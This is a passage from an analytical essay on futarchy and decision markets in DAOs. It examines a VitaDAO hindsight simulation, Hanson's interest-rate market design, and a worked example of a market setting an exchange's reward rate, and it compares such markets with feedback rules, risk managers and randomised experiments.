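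The researchers then asked whether futarchy would have made the same decisions as VitaDAO's voters on ten past proposals. They chose a separate measure for each proposal instead of using the token price, because these DAOs' tokens trade thinly and tend to follow the wider crypto market. Five proposals were measured by a yes-or-no result, such as whether a new company launched. Two were measured in money, two by an index of how well the DAO ran its own affairs, and one by a combination of money and a milestone.

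The researchers set the pass and fail values themselves instead of running markets. The pass value was what actually happened, and the fail value was their estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In one case, VitaDAO had created 10% more tokens and raised $4 million, and the researchers assumed it would have raised $500,000 without the new tokens. Futarchy gave the same result as the vote in all ten cases.

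This result provides very little evidence about futarchy, because the researchers already knew the outcomes that real traders would have had to forecast. The method can also do little to assess rejected proposals, because nobody can observe what they would have achieved. For a company that VitaDAO funded and that later launched, the researchers compared a value of 1 with an assumed 0 if the proposal had failed, so approval was bound to win. They checked that the results held when the fail values changed by 20%, but that change leaves a value of zero unchanged.

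Weidener and Shilina acknowledge most of these limits. They call the simulation exploratory, admit that hindsight may have influenced their estimates, and describe VitaDAO as a best case. They also have a financial interest in the field. Weidener worked for BIO.XYZ, a decentralised science company, and *Futarchy in decentralized science* discloses that its authors hold investments in BIO and seven of the 13 DAOs, including VitaDAO.

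One of their measures would have been hard to use in a real market. The scale for VitaDAO's elections was 0 for no completed cycle, 0.5 for one and 1 for two or more. The researchers gave VitaDAO 0.8 for two cycles with "minor procedural slippage", although two cycles should score 1 on that scale. Someone with 10,000 UP tokens on that index would have received $8,000 instead of $10,000, and would have had good grounds to dispute the score.

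## Using a market to set a single parameter

An organisation that can't agree on one good measure of everything it does may still find a good measure for judging a single parameter. In the narrowest version of futarchy, token holders or elected officials keep control of general governance, including budgets, hiring and the organisation's aims. Markets set only a few parameters, such as a fee or an incentive rate. Voters tie each parameter to one key performance indicator (KPI), a statistic fixed in advance, and set limits that the market can't cross.

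There is no known case of a binding market setting a single parameter. Jito's market decided whether to switch a fee on, but not how high it should be. MetaDAO's traders approve changes to monthly budgets, but they judge them by token price and can only accept or reject a proposed figure. The markets at Optimism and Uniswap used a KPI, but they chose who would receive grants of a fixed size. Galaxy's review of the first 62 decisions on MetaDAO mentions no parameter set by a KPI market.

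### Hanson's interest-rate markets

Hanson gave the most detailed version of this idea in his original futarchy paper, as a possible trial for a central bank. He chose monetary policy because people largely agree on which statistics show whether it worked and which few numbers a central bank can change. They disagree about how to choose those numbers. Some want independent experts to set them, some want the bank to answer to politicians, and others want it to announce a rule and stick to it.

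In his example, the government first writes a formula for a good outcome. Each quarter's score is GDP growth minus unemployment minus inflation, minus the amount by which each of the three has changed. A quarter with 3% growth, 4% unemployment and 2% inflation, in which the three figures moved by a total of 0.5 points, would score

3 − 4 − 2 − 0.5 = −3.5.

The outcome is a weighted sum of these scores over the next forty quarters. Traders buy and sell an asset whose payout rises in a straight line with the outcome. The payout can't be negative, so the government would have to shift the scale to allow for negative scores like this one.

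Every week there are three markets in this asset, called "up", "down" and "same". Trades in the "up" market stand only if the bank raises interest rates by one unit at the end of the week, trades in the "down" market only if it lowers them by one unit, and trades in the "same" market only if it leaves them unchanged. If the price in the "up" or "down" market is consistently above the price in the "same" market during the week, the bank makes that change. It also publishes the economic information that its officials now see in private. Experts who want a different rate have to persuade traders.

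This design is weak because it judges a weekly decision by a ten-year result. If the bank leaves rates alone, it can raise them seven days later, so the "up" and "same" prices differ mainly by the effect of a week's delay. Hanson, in *Futarchy Details*, recognises this problem for proposals that traders expect to pass soon anyway. He proposes deciding first whether to rule the proposal out for a long time if it fails now. A central bank could hardly do that with interest rates, because it needs to be able to change them when conditions change.

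His later post *Federal Futarchy* still lists interest-rate changes among possible American trials, with GDP and employment as the measures. It recommends trials whose options are distinct and likely to differ by more than about 1% in their expected results. A trial meant to show whether the method works should also have many similar decisions, quick results, and an existing decision process for comparison. Interest-rate decisions are frequent enough, but the effect of one small change is probably too slow and too small.

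Changes to blockchain parameters can show results much sooner. Chainscore Labs, which sells blockchain consulting, predicts that continuous markets will replace votes on numbers such as a lending protocol's liquidation threshold, the level of debt at which the protocol sells a borrower's collateral. It cites the more than $1 billion that people have deposited in blockchain prediction markets. Those deposits show demand for betting, but they don't show that markets choose good parameters.

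Optimism concluded from its grants contest that markets might suit decisions that need to scale or that depend on information people won't reveal without a reward, while councils might suit decisions that need a lot of context or close work with applicants. Resetting a parameter every month seems to be the kind of decision that might suit a market.

### A market for one incentive rate

Suppose an exchange pays $2,000 a day in rewards to the people who fund its trading pools. Its token holders let a market change this rate every 30 days by up to $500, within a range of $1,000 to $4,000. The permitted values for the next period are $1,500, $2,000 and $2,500. The KPI is trading fees minus these rewards over the 30 days.

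Five days before the period starts, a program opens a conditional market for each value. A trader's dollar splits into three conditional dollars instead of two, and traders bet on the KPI with UP and DOWN tokens. The scale for the KPI runs from zero to $600,000, so each cent of the UP price represents $6,000 of the KPI. The table shows the closing prices and the reasoning behind them.

| Daily reward | Rewards over 30 days | Expected fees | Expected fees minus rewards | UP price |
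|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $45,000 | $345,000 | $300,000 | 50.0 cents |
| $2,000 (current) | $60,000 | $375,000 | $315,000 | 52.5 cents |
| $2,500 | $75,000 | $396,000 | $321,000 | 53.5 cents |

The rate changes only if another value beats the current one by at least $5,000. Here, $2,500 beats it by $6,000, which meets the threshold. Hanson suggests replacing the fixed threshold with a statistical model fitted to the prices, and acting only if the model shows that the gap is unlikely to be noise.

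If there has been too little trading, the rate stays at $2,000 and the exchange reverses all trades. The test for whether there has been enough trading should be hard to fake, so a minimum number of traders is a poor choice, because one person can open many accounts.

Otherwise, the program makes a public random draw after trading closes. Nine times out of ten it uses the market's choice, and one time in ten it picks one of the three values at random. This gives the market's favourite a 93.3% chance of being selected and each of the other two a 3.3% chance, so traders can't treat a value's selection purely as evidence in its favour.

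Token holders may also want a council that can veto a dangerous change. The council could safely remove a value from the list before trading opens. If it could also block the result of the draw, it would probably block the random choices that looked worst, and their real chance of selection would be below 3.3%. After the draw, it should therefore be able to act only in an emergency such as a hack, in which case the exchange would reverse every trade.

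### What thirtyfold payouts cost

Chen and colleagues require dividing each gain or loss by the chance that the chosen value had of being selected. This multiplies payouts by only 1.07 if the favourite is chosen, but by 30 if any of the others is.

Suppose a trader works out that cutting the rate to $1,500 would reduce net fees to $270,000, so the UP price at that rate should be 45 cents instead of 50. The exchange funds each market with a logarithmic scoring rule and *b* = $10,000. She spends about $1,054 on 2,007 DOWN tokens, which moves the UP price to 45 cents. Events unrelated to the rate typically move monthly net fees by $75,000.

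| | If the $1,500 rate were certain | With a 3.3% chance, ordinary payouts | With a 3.3% chance, thirtyfold payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her expected profit | $50 | $1.67 | $50 |
| Typical variation in her result | $251 | $47 | $1,400 |
| The most she can lose | $1,054 | $1,054 | $31,600 |
| The most the exchange can lose on this market | $6,931 | $6,931 | $207,900 |

Scaling restores her expected profit, but she now has to set aside $31,600 to earn an average of $50. The exchange has to keep more than $200,000 available to choose between rates that differ by a few thousand dollars a month.

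The design in *Securities Based Decision Markets* moves more of this risk to the operator. The trader pays $1,054 at the start and can't lose more, but she doesn't get it back if the exchange chooses another rate. If it chooses $1,500, each DOWN token pays up to $30. The operator never has to collect more money from traders, but its possible loss no longer has a fixed limit. Her purchase alone could cost the exchange about $59,000.

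The random choices also have a direct cost. Each less profitable value comes up by chance in one period out of 30, at a cost of $21,000 for the $1,500 rate and $6,000 for the $2,000 rate. The average cost is

($21,000 + $6,000) / 30 = $900 per period.

Choosing at random in 30% of periods would reduce the largest multiplier to ten and the exchange's largest loss to about $69,000, but the random choices would cost $2,700 per period. If the exchange chose at random in every period, the multiplier would be three, and the exchange would be running an ordinary experiment.

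For a decision this small, it may be better to accept some bias and keep ordinary payouts. Hanson doubts that the temptation to mislead matters much when many traders compete, and the urn experiments support his view. But a parameter market with only one serious trader wouldn't have this competition.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests another way to avoid random choices. A company deciding between two products has private evidence about how well each would sell. It asks experts to forecast that evidence, pays them for accuracy, and then combines their forecasts with the evidence to choose a product. The company can pay every expert no matter which product it launches, because the payments don't depend on sales.

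Our exchange could secretly survey the largest funders of its pools about how they would respond to each rate, and let traders forecast the answers. But it would pay traders for predicting the answers to a biased survey even if they knew it was biased. Wang and Pfeiffer tested their method only in simulations. Each participant was a learning program with a clue that was right two-thirds of the time, and the programs made nearly the best possible use of all the clues. With human traders, the exchange would also have to keep the survey results secret and prevent traders from colluding with respondents.

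### What a fixed list solves

A fixed list of values prevents most of the attacks described in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*. Voters approve the wording once and a program carries it out, so nobody can hide the terms of a $500 increase. Large funders could still threaten to leave if the rate falls, but they would have to make the threat to the whole market and could gain at most a $500 rise per period.

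In *Questions about Futarchy*, Gelman (2005) asked which policy a government should adopt if two conflicting ones would both improve on the status quo. The list settles this question for an exchange, which can pay only one reward rate at a time and so takes the one with the highest forecast. With only three options, the exchange also doesn't need the preliminary rounds that Gelman thought a national system might need to reduce thousands of proposals to a manageable number.

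Repeating the decision helps with both measurement and research. Voters can correct an ambiguous definition after the first few periods, and traders can use the same model every month, as the forecasters of American inflation did. Each month also shows how accurate the forecast for the chosen rate was. Evidence about the forecasts for the other rates accumulates much more slowly, because with monthly decisions, random assignment selects each value about once every two and a half years.

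However, a single parameter gives traders even less to gain than a large proposal. The $6,000 difference in the example is worth one cent on the UP price. The exchange would have to set *b* at about $2.5 million for someone to earn $500 by correcting a one-cent error. For an AI forecaster that needed only $1, a *b* of about $5,000 would be enough. Unless forecasting is very cheap, routine changes are too small to attract informed traders. Buterin's original view that futarchy suits large decisions better than small ones therefore still looks right for most human traders.

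Small stakes don't prevent manipulation either. The people who fund the pools would receive another $15,000 a month if the rate rose to $2,500. Suppose the increase would lower net fees to $309,000, which makes the correct UP price 51.5 cents. The funders could push the price to 53.5 cents, enough for the increase to pass, by buying about 800 tokens for $421. Their expected trading loss would be about $8. Another trader could push the price back, but could expect to earn only about $8. The limit on each change caps the funders' gain, but moving the price costs so little that the cap may not deter them.

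*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that random choices can't rescue futarchy in general. It says they leave the market with too little influence, fail to correct its bias, or let rich people buy the policies they want. The bias, which could get a DAO's lavish conference approved, seems less serious for a small change to a reward rate, because traders can infer little about the organisation's overall health from such a change. The concern about rich people buying policies is more serious, because the funders in this example could buy a higher rate very cheaply.

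The best value for one parameter can also depend on the others. A higher reward may pay for itself when trading fees are high and lose money when they are low. Three parameters with three possible values each have 27 combinations. Choosing a combination at random in 10% of periods would give each one a 0.37% chance of being picked that way, and the least likely ones would need 270-fold payouts. Changing one parameter at a time avoids this, but each would then change only once every three months, and traders would still have to make assumptions about the other two.

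### Four candidates

A market can set a parameter only if the organisation is able to change it. Lenfi's *protocol parameters* describes three groups of settings in one lending protocol. One group can be changed at any time, another is fixed when somebody creates a lending pool, and the third is part of the program itself, so changing it would mean moving to a new program. Lenfi's interest-rate calculation and token swap fee are in the third group, so a monthly market couldn't adjust them in the current program.

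Revenue is an obvious KPI for **lending fees**, but 30 days is often too short to judge them. Borrowers may pay a higher fee for a month while they look for a cheaper lender, so the market would price in the extra revenue but not most of the later departures. Random changes would also annoy borrowers who want to know what a loan will cost.

Some fees have a more immediate purpose. One example is the stability fee at MakerDAO, which borrowers paid on loans of its dollar-pegged token, DAI. Chainscore Labs argues that token holders set this fee by sentiment and that this made DAI's price unstable. The gap between DAI's price and one dollar would be a good KPI, since it is public and can respond quickly. But a simple rule could use the same gap, raising the fee when DAI trades below one dollar and lowering it when DAI trades above.

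**Collateral limits** are a worse choice. These set how much a user can borrow against each dollar of collateral. A higher limit brings in more borrowing and more fees in an ordinary month, but can cause huge losses if the collateral suddenly falls in value. Suppose raising the limit would increase monthly net fees from $315,000 to $335,000, but would also lead to a $3 million loss once every 60 months on average. The true monthly average would be

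$335,000 − $3,000,000 / 60 = $285,000.

In a market with a range from zero to $600,000, an UP token can't pay less than zero however bad the crash is. Traders would therefore value it as if the average were

(59/60) × $335,000 ≈ $329,000,

and the market would choose a change that costs the protocol $30,000 a month. Extending the range down to −$3 million would include the loss, but a $6,000 difference would then be worth only 0.17 cents. Few organisations would want to choose such a limit at random anyway.

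**Incentive rates** are the best of these candidates. An organisation can change them easily, people respond within days, and a poor choice for one month rarely does lasting damage. The main weakness is that a 30-day KPI undervalues rewards that attract users who stay after the month ends. Measuring over 90 days would help, but the rates set in later months would also affect the result.

A parameter can quickly turn into a much more complicated decision, as with the location of Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference. *Futarchy & Decision markets for deciding next Devcon*, a forum proposal from the prediction market service Seer One, would have opened advisory markets on attendance and visitor satisfaction for each possible host city of the 2026 event. In its invented example, traders expect 7,119 people and a rating of 4.33 out of 5 in Buenos Aires, and 5,652 people and 4.22 in Durban.

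The attendance gap is worth almost 15 cents in a market with a range from zero to 10,000, while the satisfaction gap is worth less than 3 cents on a scale from 1 to 5. A participant suggested using only the part of the scale where past ratings had fallen. If that part were 3 to 5, the satisfaction gap would double to 5.5 cents.

A Devcon organiser objected that announcing the options would weaken the team's position when negotiating with hotels and venues. The organiser also thought market prices would have counted against Bogotá, a past choice the organiser considered important and good. Seer One's supporters replied that the team could ignore the prices, and that anyone who believed in Bogotá could have bet on it. But if the team valued Bogotá for reasons other than attendance and ratings, even perfect forecasts of those measures would have left those reasons out. Traders also get few chances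 to learn, because the conference happens only every year or two.

In the end, both sides preferred the simpler idea of forecasting attendance at each talk so that organisers could assign rooms of the right size. This needs no conditional markets, because every talk takes place and someone can count the audience. The remaining problem was how to count people without publishing pictures of them. In *Futarchy At Devcon*, an earlier discussion started by GraemeB, a team member had worried that market predictions of speakers' popularity might be self-fulfilling. A milder version of this problem could arise if a talk gets a bigger room because of its forecast.

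### Rules, risk managers and ordinary forecasts

A market should be compared with other ways to set a parameter, and many parameters already have a good one. One such method is a feedback rule, which adjusts the parameter automatically as conditions change. For example, many lending protocols raise their interest rate as borrowers use up the available deposits, which attracts more deposits and discourages new loans. The rule acts at once, costs almost nothing to run and needs no traders.

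Feedback works badly when the effect is small compared with other changes. Suppose the exchange tried $2,000 a day for one month and $2,500 the next, then kept whichever rate had produced higher net fees. It would choose correctly only about 52% of the time if the true difference were $6,000 and unrelated factors changed net fees by $75,000 a month. A market could do better if traders understood why the other changes had happened or what was likely to change next month.

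Paid risk managers can also use that kind of knowledge. Consensys reports that in a preliminary vote in 2022, holders of Aave's token backed a proposal to hire the risk firm Chaos Labs, with about 650,000 tokens in favour. A specialist firm can examine several parameters together, simulate a crash and explain its advice. It can also react within hours, whereas the market in the example takes five days. These are large advantages for collateral limits, where the worst outcomes are rare and a slow response can be expensive. But the firm may have its own interests, and token holders may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

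Paying the firm a share of the results, as in the single-expert arrangement that Chen and colleagues studied, could help. A manager who received 5% of the exchange's net fees would earn $300 more on average by recommending $2,500 instead of $2,000. The payment would have to cover a period long enough to stop the manager from favouring quick gains. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that it is still unclear how best to pay several advisers whose recommendations conflict, which is the situation a market is designed to handle.

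An organisation can also use ordinary forecasts and leave the decision to people or a rule. Econlib gives an example from September 2008. Two days after Lehman Brothers failed, prices of inflation-linked US government bonds implied inflation of only 1.23% a year for the next five years. The Federal Reserve met that day and left its interest rate at 2%, while hinting that inflation would probably be above its 2% target. Getting this forecast from the bond market required no conditional trades or random interest rates. Bond prices also depend on how easily investors can sell the bonds, especially in a crisis, so they aren't a pure inflation forecast. Even so, the example illustrates how a market can improve a policy decision without choosing the policy.

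### Why not just run the experiment?

The strongest objection to parameter markets is that the parameters that are easiest to bet on are often also the easiest to test by experiment. A good market and a good experiment both need a small set of options, a clear metric, quick results and many repetitions, and the experiment produces evidence that anyone can examine.

Suppose the exchange has 60 similar trading pools and randomly assigns 20 to each reward rate. General changes in the crypto market affect all three groups, so they largely cancel out in the comparison. If each pool's net fees also vary by 10% a month for reasons specific to that pool, the example's 1.9% difference between two rates would be about twice its standard error after a year. That is reasonable evidence, and the exchange could get it without running a decision market. If it instead picked one rate at random for the whole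 exchange each month, it would need around 1,250 months at each rate to get equally clear evidence.

A market is most useful when the organisation can't run a clean experiment by dividing its users or pools into groups. Reward rates may be an example. Funders can move their money from a low-paying pool to a high-paying one, so an experiment would exaggerate how much new money a higher rate would attract if every pool offered it. Traders could allow for this, and for other factors such as a rival exchange's plan to launch next month. But without clean comparisons, it would be hard to check whether they had done so correctly.

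Forecasts could also make experiments cheaper by helping to choose what to test. An exchange with ten possible reward rates could open a market on each, test three chosen at random, and pay traders according to the results. It could then use the prices in the other seven markets to decide what to test next. This is a small version of Dynomight's suggestion to carry out five of a hundred proposals, and it needs payouts only 3.3 times the usual size.

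DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, argue that predictions made before a study can improve its design and make the results easier to interpret. They collected forecasts for three studies that a development economics journal had provisionally accepted, and varied how they asked the questions. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when they answered on a slider with a wider range. In a market, traders can profit by correcting such an error, but in a parameter market with few traders, the choice of range could still affect the forecasts as well as how clearly they show small differences.

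There may also be a political reason to use a market even when an experiment is possible. *Federal Futarchy* highly values decisions that are visibly free of politics and corruption. If token holders suspect that the team sets rewards to benefit its friends, they may trust a price that anybody can challenge. A randomised test with published data would offer much of the same protection, and the people receiving the rewards would find it harder to buy the result.
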